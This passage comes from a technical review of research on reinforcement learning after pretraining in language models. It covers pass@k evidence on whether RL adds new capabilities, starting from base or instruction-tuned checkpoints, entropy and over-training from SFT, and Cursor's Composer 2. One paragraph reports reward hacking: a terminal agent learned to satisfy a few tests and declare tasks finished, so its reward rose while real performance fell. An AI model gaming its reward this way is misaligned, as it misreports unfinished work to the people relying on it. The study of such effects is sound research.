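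The starting checkpoint's results at the largest sampling budgets need some caution. If attempts are independent and the model is unchanged, going from 1,024 to 2,048 attempts should add, on average, at most twice as much as going from 512 to 1,024. For graph colouring, it added 36 points, compared with 4 for the earlier doubling. This suggests that the sampling or scoring differed between budgets.

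The starting checkpoint often wrote its answers in a form that the checking program didn't expect. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and made the program accept more forms, changes that the original ProRL evaluation lacked. Without them, a model that had learned only the answer format could have looked as if it had learned to solve the puzzle.

### Tool use as a possible exception

RL may be able to help more when a model can look things up. To find the nationality of a film's director, a model may need one search for the director's name and a second that uses it. If it can search only once, more attempts won't help much. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measured pass@(k, T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt is limited to T rounds of tool use.

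One study defines two kinds of improvement for a given T. Capability expansion means that the RL-trained model can solve at least one question that the starting checkpoint could not solve even with unlimited attempts. Efficiency improvement means that both models can solve a question, but the RL-trained model is more likely to solve it in a single attempt. A model could solve almost any question with unlimited attempts, so in practice the study counted a question as unsolvable after 64 failed attempts.

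Their "base" model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is already post-trained. They trained one copy with GRPO on 200 questions and another with SFT on worked examples for the same questions. The table shows how many of 100 test questions of each kind the models solved at least once in 64 attempts. In the two search categories, the models could make up to five searches.

| Test questions | Start | After SFT | After RL | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
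|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the RL-trained model scored slightly lower with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but higher with about four or more. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern.

The numbers are small, though. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. The model also gained or lost six maths questions, even though its training didn't include maths. Across the two search categories combined, it gained ten questions and lost two (p ≈ 0.04), which is modest evidence from one 7B model. The difference between RL and SFT is clearer. On dependent searches, the RL-trained model solved nine questions that the SFT model didn't,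 and the SFT model solved only one that the RL-trained model didn't. SFT also cut the average number of different search sequences per question from 40 to 15, while the average after RL was 46.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the model could do, but they attribute this to a shift towards strategies it already had. Both the starting checkpoint and the RL-trained model gained little from searches beyond the second. RL mostly made the model better at using two searches to reach a correct answer.

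### A little help from a teacher

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. The method first gives the model 256 attempts at each training question and picks 20 to 43 questions that the model solves very rarely or not at all. It then trains the model with SFT on a teacher model's solutions to those questions, followed by GRPO on questions in a chosen range of difficulty. This cycle runs three times.

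The paper calls all five of its starting checkpoints base models, but only Qwen2.5-7B clearly is one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B are post-trained, and "Qwen3-8B" is normally the name of a post-trained release. On three maths benchmarks, the method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, 538 test questions had no success in 256 attempts before training, and 226 of them had at least one afterwards. The number of unsolved questions fell only to 350, so the models must have failed on 38 questions that they had solved before training.

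That is six gains for every loss, but the starting scores look wrong. Cai and colleagues report that the 8B DeepSeek model scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.7% for a much smaller DeepSeek reasoning model, averaged over single attempts. Perhaps a token limit cut off the 8B model's responses, or the checker couldn't parse its answers. In either case, the model may already have been able to solve some of the "unsolved" questions. Some counts are also inconsistent, as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 86 unsolved questions in one table, but its pass@256 scores imply 53.

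Qwen2.5-7B is the best test of the method on a base model, and its result is more modest. After training, it solved 15 of the 50 test questions it had previously left unsolved. Among the training questions, it became able to solve 21 of the 61 it previously couldn't, but it could no longer solve 11 others. Cai and colleagues don't report results for a version trained only on the teacher's solutions, so it's unclear how much the RL contributed.

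### What a run of failures shows

Both sides of this dispute treat a question with no successes as unsolved. If a model solves a question with probability p, its chance of failing n independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the failures, at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. The last column of the table shows how often a group of eight responses would contain at least one success at that rate.

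| Attempts, all failed | Success rate could be as high as | Groups of eight with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% | 31% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 9% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% | 0.29% |

Each of the questions that Zhai and colleagues count as gained could therefore have had a success rate of 4% before training, which is easily high enough for ordinary RL to improve. The 4% bound also applies to each question separately, so among hundreds of unsolved questions, a few probably have higher rates, and RL is most likely to turn those into successes.

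The same caution applies to losses. The success rate on a question that ProRL "lost" may have fallen from one in 4,000 attempts to one in 20,000, which would make no difference to users.

With a very large number of attempts, a model can also get answers right by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guesses would hit the correct answer at least once 23% of the time in 256 attempts, 64% of the time in 1,024, and almost always in 8,192. Models don't guess evenly over that range, but a model with more varied answers will be right by luck more often, and RL reduces that variety. On AIME 2024, the first version of ProRL solved 83.3% of questions in 8,192 attempts, against 93.3% for its starting checkpoint, and some of that drop may come from fewer lucky guesses.

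Programming problems are better evidence, because a guess rarely passes every test. Losses outnumber gains there too, but the imbalance is smaller. The first version of ProRL lost 21 problems and gained 10 on LiveCodeBench v5, a difference that is barely significant at the usual 5% level. Yue and colleagues' sample, with four lost and one gained, is too small to add much.

A success rate can also be too low to be useful. With a program to check the results, someone could sample thousands of graph colourings from ProRL's starting checkpoint and keep a valid one, but this would take thousands of times as much compute as a single response. Without a checker, a correct answer among 4,096 responses is of little use, because nobody knows which one it is. So whether ProRL added a new capability depends on how many attempts are practical. It did if the limit is ten, but mostly didn't if the limit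 is 4,096. Researchers should choose the limit before they see the results, based on how people will use the model.

### Whether RL deserves the credit

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) think the dispute puts too much weight on the label "RL". They use the term "accessible support" for everything a model can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training. They define elicitation as making behaviours inside this set more common, and creation as enlarging the set.

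Li and Liu start from the formula for reinforcement learning (RL) with a KL penalty, in which a strong penalty keeps the model close to what it could already do. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on successful responses can have a similar effect. If RL beats SFT that uses ordinary human examples, the reason may be that a checker found rare successes that those examples didn't contain. Li and Liu therefore recommend comparing RL with SFT on responses selected by the same checker.

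In their view, creating a capability requires changing which attempts the model makes or what information it has. Search can preserve promising partial solutions, and rewards for intermediate steps can guide the model through a long task. Tools and stronger models can supply information it lacks. They accept that RL can find strategies no human has demonstrated, but attribute this to reward combined with search, interaction or new information.

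Several of these results fit. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more questions than its base model at every k they tested. The gains Cai and colleagues report also depended on a teacher. The tool-use study fits less well, because the starting checkpoint and the RL-trained model had the same search tool, so access to it can't explain the difference between them.

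Li and Liu offer no experiments, and they acknowledge that there is no single correct way to measure accessible support. Graph colouring is outside the starting checkpoint's support at ten attempts but mostly inside it at 4,096, so their distinction doesn't settle the ProRL case unless we fix the number of attempts.

Li and Liu may also underrate ordinary RL. Each step samples from the updated model, so later steps can find responses that the original would almost never have produced. In the key-and-hammer games, one model learned to switch tools at an obstacle where it had never tried switching, without a search procedure or teacher. Li and Liu could reply that the model already switched tools at other obstacles. Whether RL added a capability then depends on whether switching tools counts as one behaviour or as a separate behaviour for each obstacle.

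Long tasks also make it hard to tell whether RL added a capability. If a puzzle takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole puzzle about once in 1,024 attempts. If RL raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will solve the puzzle about 60% of the time without having learned a new step. Wu and colleagues suggest that something like this may explain why ProRL kept its lead on some puzzles, but they haven't tested the idea. It is hard to test on a released model because outsiders seldom know which steps or combinations were in the pretraining data. Experiments that control the pretraining data avoid that problem, but they use much smaller models.

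## Starting from a base model or from an instruction-tuned one

When developers release both a base model and a post-trained version, usually labelled "Instruct", an RL run can start from either. Several teams have run the same RL on both, and the two usually performed similarly on the trained task. The starting point mattered more when earlier training had taught skills that the task needed, or had left the model overconfident in its answers.

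### Different starts, similar endings

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to answer factual questions using a search engine. A model could search several times and earned a reward only if its final answer exactly matched the correct one. At both 3 and 7 billion parameters, the Instruct models started with higher rewards and learned faster than the base models, but by the end of the 500-step runs their training rewards were very similar.

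The test scores were further apart. The table gives the average percentage of exact answers across seven question sets. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is an older RL algorithm than GRPO.

| Model and algorithm | RL from base | RL from Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 30.3 | 32.5 |
| 3B, GRPO | 31.2 | 33.6 |
| 7B, PPO | 43.1 | 38.5 |
| 7B, GRPO | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| 14B, PPO | 47.9 | 43.3 |

The 3B and 7B Instruct models averaged 27.0 and 30.4 with retrieved passages in the prompt but no RL. Jin and colleagues didn't test the base models before RL because they failed to follow the instructions.

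At 7B, the better starting model depends on the algorithm, and other settings matter just as much. Sampling one response per prompt instead of five, which turns GRPO into the simpler REINFORCE method, raised the 7B base model's average from 35.0 to 41.0. This 6.0-point gain is larger than the 4.6-point difference between starting from the base model and starting from the instruction-tuned one.

The 3B models differ more consistently by question type than in their averages, so two checkpoints with similar averages can still be good at different things. Under both algorithms, starting from the base model gave better results on all three sets of general questions, while starting from the Instruct model gave better results on all four sets that require combining several facts. On Bamboogle, one of those four, the PPO scores were 8.8 from the base model and 26.4 from the Instruct model.

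*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained 7B Qwen2.5 models on puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth, and the model must work out which characters lie. Before RL, the base model solved 14% of the puzzles, and the Instruct model used for the main run solved 19%. After 3,600 steps, the Instruct model solved 89%. The paper gives no final score for the base model, but reports that accuracy and reward grew at nearly the same rate from both starting models, with the Instruct model slightly ahead.

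The starting scores help explain this. On puzzles with three characters, the base model solved 34% and the Instruct model 40%. If every puzzle of a given size is equally hard, 96% of the base model's groups of eight attempts and 98% of the Instruct model's would contain both a success and a failure. With five characters, 53% and 61% of groups would. Both models therefore had plenty of successes to learn from on the smaller puzzles. The base model solved none of the training puzzles with six or seven characters, while the Instruct model solved 6% of those with six and 2% of those with seven.

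In the third comparison, the model has a lower-stakes task. It reads a conversation and picks the service the user needs, such as hotel or train booking. In *Improving Generalization in Intent Detection*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with about 150 steps of GRPO, and its accuracy rose from 23.2% to 93.3%. The base model learned more slowly but ended within about half a point of the Instruct model on attractions, restaurants and trains, and 2.6 points behind on hotels. It also needed a stricter reward. When the team rewarded any response that contained the required lines, the base model padded its responses with irrelevant text, while the Instruct model's responses stayed the same length.

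Feng and colleagues take their result as a sign that models acquire their abilities mainly in pretraining and that later training helps models use them. That may be right, but all three comparisons used Qwen2.5, so they are evidence about only one model family. A base model may also have seen many instructions already, as Olmo 3 did in mid-training, which would reduce the difference between the two starting points.

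These comparisons also cover only the trained task and closely related ones. A base model that has learned to label conversations may still be poor at everything else people expect of an assistant. So if the two models tie on the target task, the Instruct model is the better starting point for someone who wants to change one behaviour and keep the rest.

### When earlier training supplies missing skills

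To choose a starting point for Intern-S1, an open model for scientific work, its developers fine-tuned the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small model, each with and without continued pretraining first. Starting from the instruction-tuned version helped only on a coding benchmark. The developers guess that its post-training had added coding skill, but in other subjects had mostly brought out what the base model could already do. They didn't test this explanation. The comparison is also only indirect evidence about RL, because it measured the models after fine-tuning rather than after RL.

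A stronger case comes from agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-8B. They call it a base model, but it is post-trained, so they are comparing a released model with and without extra SFT. The model's average score on four benchmarks was 5.7 before any new training, 12.5 after SFT on 78,000 worked examples, and 19.4 after SFT and RL.

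To find out what the SFT contributed, they ran the same RL from four starting models. The released model without SFT ended with the lowest score. A second model had SFT on all 78,000 examples. The other two had SFT on about 13,600 examples each, one on a narrow range of sources, mainly shell commands and bug fixes, and the other on a random sample of the full, more varied set. These two scored about the same after SFT, but after RL the model trained on the varied examples was well ahead.

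Yao and colleagues explain this by distinguishing skills from behaviours. They say SFT teaches single steps, such as installing a package, while RL mostly teaches when to take them, for example only after checking the current state. If so, RL in a few subjects should help in others. They ran RL on about 800 tasks, all in debugging and system administration, and the share of held-out tasks solved across eight subjects rose from 32.3% to 49.2%. Training on all eight subjects raised it to 53.9%. The result fits their account, although some of the gain could come from the model getting used to the software it worked in.

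The starting checkpoint also affected reward hacking. In an earlier experiment, the team gave partial credit for passing some of a task's tests. The model with narrow SFT learned to satisfy a few tests and then declare the task finished, so its training reward rose while its benchmark scores fell. The same reward improved benchmark scores when training started from the varied SFT checkpoint. The varied SFT dataset was also almost six times as large in this experiment, so variety may not be the only cause.

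RL sometimes works without SFT. TMax-RL-8B, an agent that other researchers trained with RL alone, averaged 14.6 in Yao and colleagues' tests, more than their own model scored after SFT, though TMax-RL-8B used different agent software and several times as many training tasks. Yao and colleagues also think that stronger models, which already have the basic skills, can go straight to RL.

Starting from a specialised model can also cause problems. Xie and colleagues tried Qwen2.5-Math-7B on their logic puzzles, but it kept writing Python code where their format didn't allow it, and penalties didn't fully stop this.

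### Entropy, or how many alternatives remain

SFT makes some responses more likely at the expense of others, so it can leave RL with fewer alternatives to try. Researchers track this with entropy, which measures how spread out the model's choices are. For one token position, it is

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

where p(v) is the probability of token v. Trainers average this over the positions in sampled responses. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token. With natural logarithms, a choice among n equally likely tokens has an entropy of log n, so an entropy of 2.0 is like choosing evenly among about seven tokens.

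Low entropy hurts RL when a useful first step has become so rare that few groups of responses include it.

*DeReason* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked entropy during GRPO from Qwen3-4B-Base and from the same model after SFT. The base model's entropy started at about 2.0, dropped steeply in the first 20 steps and settled below 0.10. The SFT model's entropy started at about 0.30, fell more slowly and ended above the base model's. So a high starting entropy doesn't last, and much of it may be variety in wording or format that never leads to a correct answer.

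The scores favoured the SFT start despite its lower entropy. These are averages over four tests of knowledge and reasoning, for models trained on one set of mostly scientific problems:

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 27.9 |
| RL only | 37.6 |
| SFT only | 41.8 |
| SFT, then RL on randomly chosen problems | 42.9 |
| SFT on easier problems, then RL on harder ones | 43.8 |

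The SFT examples came from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a post-trained model of the same size. The RL-only run, unlike the others, had no teacher, so the table can't show how much entropy itself matters.

For Intern-S1, the difference was much smaller. On a set of maths problems, the model that started from the base version had an entropy of 0.19, compared with 0.15 for one that started from the instruction-tuned version and had continued pretraining. The developers expected that adjusting the RL settings could usually make up for a gap of that size.

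### Models that have stopped learning well

With enough SFT, the loss of alternatives becomes a real obstacle. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, trained EvoLM-4B, a base model whose pretraining data excluded the test questions, on maths solutions for either 2 or 32 passes through the data. Entropy was 0.184 after 2 passes and 0.024 after 32. The model with 32 passes scored slightly higher before RL, but gained less from the same GRPO training:

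| Starting checkpoint | Average before RL | Average after RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes of SFT | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 passes of SFT | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| 32 passes, then repaired | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

Liu and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity, meaning that the model responds less well to further training. During RL, the over-trained model had larger gradients but its weights moved less, possibly because successive gradients pointed in different directions and partly cancelled out.

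The repair in the last row begins by averaging the over-trained weights with those of the original base model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=0.5\,\theta_{\text{over-trained}}+0.5\,\theta_{\text{base}}.$$

It then restores the base values of the few neurons that contribute most to the model's overconfident predictions. The repaired model had the lowest score before RL and the highest afterwards. Averaging alone brought the final score to 17.0, which was most of the recovery. The method needs the base model's weights, so it can't be used on releases such as Qwen3 32B, which have no public base model.

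Thirty-two passes is an extreme case, and Yao and colleagues used only one. Liu and colleagues also repeated the comparison with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on simulated customer service. After RL, the over-trained version did worse on retail requests (70.3 against 78.3) but better on airline requests (19.9 against 16.1).

### When a high score is a bad sign

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* shows a similar problem at ordinary amounts of SFT. The researchers trained hundreds of models on maths, using more than a million GPU-hours. In one comparison, making eight passes through the SFT data instead of two gave a better score before RL but a worse one afterwards. With Qwen3-4B-Base, repeating the data raised the score before RL well above the original model's but made the final score worse. Training on the shortest solutions raised scores quickly during SFT, but the models ended up behind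 those trained on solutions of mixed length.

For Llama3-8B-Instruct, scores after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in scores after RL. The researchers looked for better predictors and tested how well each one ranked the checkpoints. In the table, a score of 1 means the predicted order matched the final order exactly.

| Predictor, measured before RL | Llama3-8B, varying amount of SFT | Mistral-NeMo-12B, varying amount of SFT | Llama3-8B, varying SFT data | Mistral-NeMo-12B, varying SFT data |
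|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Loss on held-out SFT examples | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |

Held-out loss measures how badly the model predicts example solutions outside its training data. It rises when the model starts to memorise its training examples, even while its test scores are still improving. The last two columns leave it blank because models trained on different kinds of examples share no held-out set.

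Pass@1 still ranked the checkpoints fairly well. The study covers only maths and GRPO, and its final scores are the best from several runs and checkpoints. It compares versions of the same model after different SFT, so it offers less guidance on choosing between a base model and its Instruct version.

### What to measure before choosing

Sampling from a checkpoint before RL helps to forecast whether a run will work, and it can also be used to rank several candidates. The most useful comparison covers both pass@1 and pass@64, on the prompts and at the temperature planned for the run. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) points out that greedy decoding measures ability at the wrong temperature. Each model needs a prompt format that suits it, since a base model may fail only because the format is unfamiliar.

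Entropy is worth recording, mainly as a warning. Of Liu and colleagues' three checkpoints, the one with the least SFT had the highest entropy (0.281) but a smaller gap between pass@1 and pass@k than the checkpoint with two passes (13.7 points against 15.3). The over-trained checkpoint had the smallest gap, 11.2 points. Unless pass@1 is already high, very low entropy together with a small gap suggests that RL has few correct answers to reinforce. Held-out loss is a quick first filter among checkpoints from the same SFT run, because a checkpoint with both a lower score and a higher loss than another is unlikely to match it after RL.

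Short trial runs can mislead, because Instruct models tend to improve earlier even when the base model later catches up. If the measurements don't show which of two candidates is better, it's safer to train both for the planned length with several seeds, then compare them on each kind of question as well as on average.

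## What training from an earlier point adds

Qwen's developers haven't disclosed the synthetic maths and code in its pretraining data, so when RL brings out a skill in a Qwen model, outsiders can't tell whether pretraining had already taught it. Some researchers avoid this problem by pretraining small models themselves. Companies have a more practical reason to start from an earlier training stage, which is to add knowledge that a released model lacks, as in Qu's acquisition-limited cases.

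### RL settles on one way of answering

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text mixed with worked solutions from three datasets. The solutions in each dataset have a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use two different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. They then ran RL, mostly with PPO, on grade-school problems from GSM8K and rewarded only correct final answers.

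A 150M model already trained on all three datasets switched to answering almost entirely in TinyGSM's style within one pass through the problems. Most of the gain in pass@1 came during this switch, while pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training. A KL penalty ten times stronger preserved some ordinary-language answers, with similar pass@1 and no drop in pass@64.

RL usually settled on the format in which the model was most accurate, but not always. Before RL, one model wrote 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's style and 28% in TinyGSM's, and RL moved it to TinyGSM's, which was the more accurate of the two. A second model, pretrained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1, started with a similar mixture of formats and was also more accurate in TinyGSM's, but RL moved it to OpenMathInstruct1's and it ended up less accurate than the first model. RL moved a 1B model to ordinary language,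 which had been its rarest format and wasn't its most accurate. So measuring how common and how accurate a behaviour is before RL, which anyone can do with a released model, isn't always enough to predict whether RL will amplify it.

On harder problems, the pretraining data mattered more than RL. The table gives the 1B models' pass@1 on MATH-500 before and after RL on GSM8K.

| Worked solutions in pretraining | Before RL | After RL |
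|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 (four passes) | 8.6 | 12.6 |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4 | 43.6 |
| All three | 33.4 | 43.8 |

Adding OpenMathInstruct2 to TinyGSM raised the starting score by almost 29 points, and RL then added about 10. Part of OpenMathInstruct2 contains problems modelled on the MATH training set, so the model had already trained on similar questions before RL began.

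### RL before pretraining has finished

For *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, a team at Harvard pretrained a 1B model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them maths, and saved checkpoints. They then trained each checkpoint separately with GRPO alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by GRPO. The SFT data had one worked solution per problem.

After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, GRPO without SFT raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, it did about as well as SFT followed by GRPO. At earlier checkpoints, some random seeds failed to improve, and the reported results are from seeds that did improve. In one comparison, a seed that worked and one that didn't had nearly the same training reward, and the difference showed only on held-out problems.

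GRPO alone raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT came first, it raised pass@32 substantially, and GRPO then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The team concludes that the narrowing other researchers have seen comes from the SFT stage, and suggests that a model already trained on solutions to the same questions has less left to discover.

That explanation doesn't easily fit the crossing curves that Yue and colleagues found for base models on maths. Those models may have seen many worked solutions in pretraining, which could have a similar effect to SFT. Alternatively, 32 attempts may be too few to show the crossing. They are also too few to establish a new capability.

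The result also depends on how many worked solutions are available. With all of the roughly 23 solutions per problem in the dataset, SFT alone beat GRPO alone on pass@8 and pass@32.

On the harder MATH problems, GRPO alone scored lower than SFT followed by GRPO. A 4B model pretrained on the same text started with higher scores but gained no more from RL. A 1B model pretrained with 10 billion extra tokens, mostly maths, gained much more, and GRPO alone then matched SFT. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the larger model needed about four times as much compute as the original, while the extra data needed only 20% more. But the extra data included about 1.1 billion tokens of solutions to MATH-style problems, so some of the benefit may come from its similarity to the test problems.

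### Shortcuts that pretraining never showed

The clearest case of RL adding something new comes from an artificial language. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, by three researchers at University College London, describes a system of 20 letters. Each letter can expand into one or more longer strings, and any of those strings can contract back into its letter. The researchers pretrained a small model on random chains of single steps, then used GRPO to teach it to reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens.

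For the harder problems, working one step at a time takes too many tokens, so the model has to combine steps. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", the model can go straight from "bae" to "a". The pretraining data contained no such shortcuts.

On the two hardest levels, which have 32 problems between them, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem. That puts its average success rate below about 0.01%. After GRPO, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. This is a new capability by the practical definition used here, although it depends on the token limit, since the pretrained model might have solved some of these problems by a longer method if it had been allowed more tokens.

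RL could start because 60% of the training problems had step-by-step solutions that fitted within the limit. The model first became more reliable at single steps. Shortcuts that merged a sequence of steps started to spread around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500, so most of the change would not have appeared in a short run.

The researchers also tested rejection fine-tuning, which repeatedly trains the model to imitate its own successful responses. It improved faster at first, then levelled off well below GRPO on the hardest problems. The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so a successful response could include invalid steps, and imitation copied those too. GRPO can discourage them. Suppose n of G responses succeed, and a particular kind of step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Leaving aside clipping and the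 KL penalty, GRPO makes that step more likely if

$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight responses succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and four failures, the result is 1/2 − 4/6, or about −0.17. GRPO discourages the step, while rejection fine-tuning imitates it. In the experiment, rejection fine-tuning produced far more invalid shortcuts.

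The researchers controlled the pretraining data, so they could also test which features of it mattered for RL. Models that had seen contractions in long unbroken runs discovered shortcuts sooner. A control model that had seen about as many contractions as one of these models, but more scattered, did little better than a model that had seen few. As in Qu's experiments, knowing the individual steps usually wasn't enough.

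They then repeated the main test with Qwen3-4B, probably the post-trained release, on simplifying logic circuits. SFT first taught the model some invented gate symbols and how to remove one gate at a time. It could then solve 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solutions fitted the token limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly used a related simplification that training had never required, but it never found a structurally different one in 11 chances. So a post-trained model can also learn shortcuts this way, at least after some SFT on the individual steps.

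### Composer 2: more code, then RL

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used a much larger version of this approach. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding agent with continued pretraining on code, followed by large-scale RL. Training started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token.

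Cursor's launch announcement didn't mention Kimi, an omission that Aman Sanger of Cursor later called "a miss". Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's 20 March statement confirming that K2.5 was the foundation of Cursor's model. Cursor calls K2.5 its "base model", but the version it benchmarked could already work as a coding agent, so it was post-trained. Cursor names no earlier K2.5 checkpoint, so it probably started from the finished release, though it doesn't say so outright.

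To choose a starting checkpoint, Cursor tested models on coding knowledge, keeping track of a file through many edits, and predicting Cursor's private code. K2.5 answered 83.2% of the knowledge questions, against 68.9% for DeepSeek V3.2, but DeepSeek did better on the other two tests. Sanger's statement that K2.5 was strongest on "perplexity-based evals" (tests of text prediction) doesn't match these results. Cursor chose K2.5 for its overall strength and because it ran efficiently on the company's systems.

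Cursor ignored coding-agent benchmark scores when choosing a starting model, because RL can change agent skills so much that those scores are less useful. For a large RL run, a model's knowledge may therefore matter more than its initial skill as an agent. This differs from the advice to rank checkpoints by pass@k, which comes from much smaller runs on maths.

The continued pretraining was meant to give the model more coding knowledge before RL trained it to use that knowledge. Most of it used sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter stage with longer sequences and a brief round of SFT followed. To check whether continued pretraining helped RL, Cursor trained three versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, with different amounts of continued pretraining but the same SFT and RL. Checkpoints with a lower prediction loss before RL earned higher rewards after a fixed number of RL steps.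 The evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from only three checkpoints of one model, and longer RL might have narrowed the differences.

The table compares the starting model, K2.5, with Composer 2. Cursor ran the tests in its own harness, and Moonshot's scores for K2.5 are in brackets.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (Cursor's internal coding tasks) | 36.0 | 61.3 |
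| SWE-bench Multilingual (fixing reported bugs) | 65.1 (73.0) | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 47.3 (50.8) | 61.7 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points higher than K2.5 in Cursor's harness, but only 0.7 points higher than the score Moonshot reported for K2.5. Composer 2 was trained in Cursor's harness and K2.5 wasn't, so some of the 8.6-point gain may come from familiarity with that harness's tools. The scores also don't separate the effects of continued pretraining from those of RL. That would require testing a version trained with RL alone.

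Composer 2's average score and its best score across K attempts both improved during RL. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new solutions. Rare successes may instead have become common, as with OpenForge RL's tool-using agent.

Specialising a model can also displace other things it has learned. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Federico Cassano, who worked on Composer 2, argued that a model has finite capacity, so taking in more coding data means freeing its weights from "distractions". That may suit a company selling a coding agent, but someone who wants to change one behaviour and keep everything else would want to know what had been removed.

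Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, started from K2.5 again. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Cursor followed the same recipe but made two main changes to the RL stage. One was feedback on single turns, such as a call to the wrong tool. A teacher model receives a written hint about the mistake, which makes it less likely to choose the wrong tool and more likely to choose a valid one. Training then moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities for that turn only.

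The other change was that Cursor selected and created harder tasks during the RL run, because the model had started solving most of its training problems and had less to learn from them. Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2.

### An open mid-training recipe

Cursor hasn't shown how much continued pretraining contributed to its finished agent. At NVIDIA, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such training more directly in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. They gave NVIDIA's Nemotron models between 65 and 500 billion tokens of mid-training, then applied the same SFT to models with and without it. Most of the mid-training data was code repositories, proposed code changes and related material. Another 20% was repeated from pretraining to limit forgetting, and 10% was records of agents at work.

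For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has 30 billion parameters, the average success rates after SFT were:

| Mid-training tokens | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 55.8 | 32.0 | 22.6 |
| 100 billion | 64.1 | 57.4 | 34.9 | 22.5 |
| 500 billion | 64.5 | 62.8 | 35.5 | 23.6 |

On the first and third benchmarks, most of the gain came from the first 100 billion tokens. The larger Nemotron 3.5 Super improved from 11.7 to 15.7 on DeepSWE, a set of long coding tasks, but lost one or two points on SWE-bench Multilingual and Pro.

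Most of the gain from mid-training came from the agent recordings. In an earlier 100-billion-token test, mid-training without them raised Lightning's post-SFT score on SWE-bench Verified from 59.7 to 60.5, and adding them raised it to 63.5. Since these recordings resemble SFT data, a longer SFT stage might have produced a similar gain. Singhal and colleagues didn't compare mid-training with spending the same number of tokens on SFT or pretraining. They kept the share of recordings small partly because too much SFT-like training can make a model harder to improve with RL.

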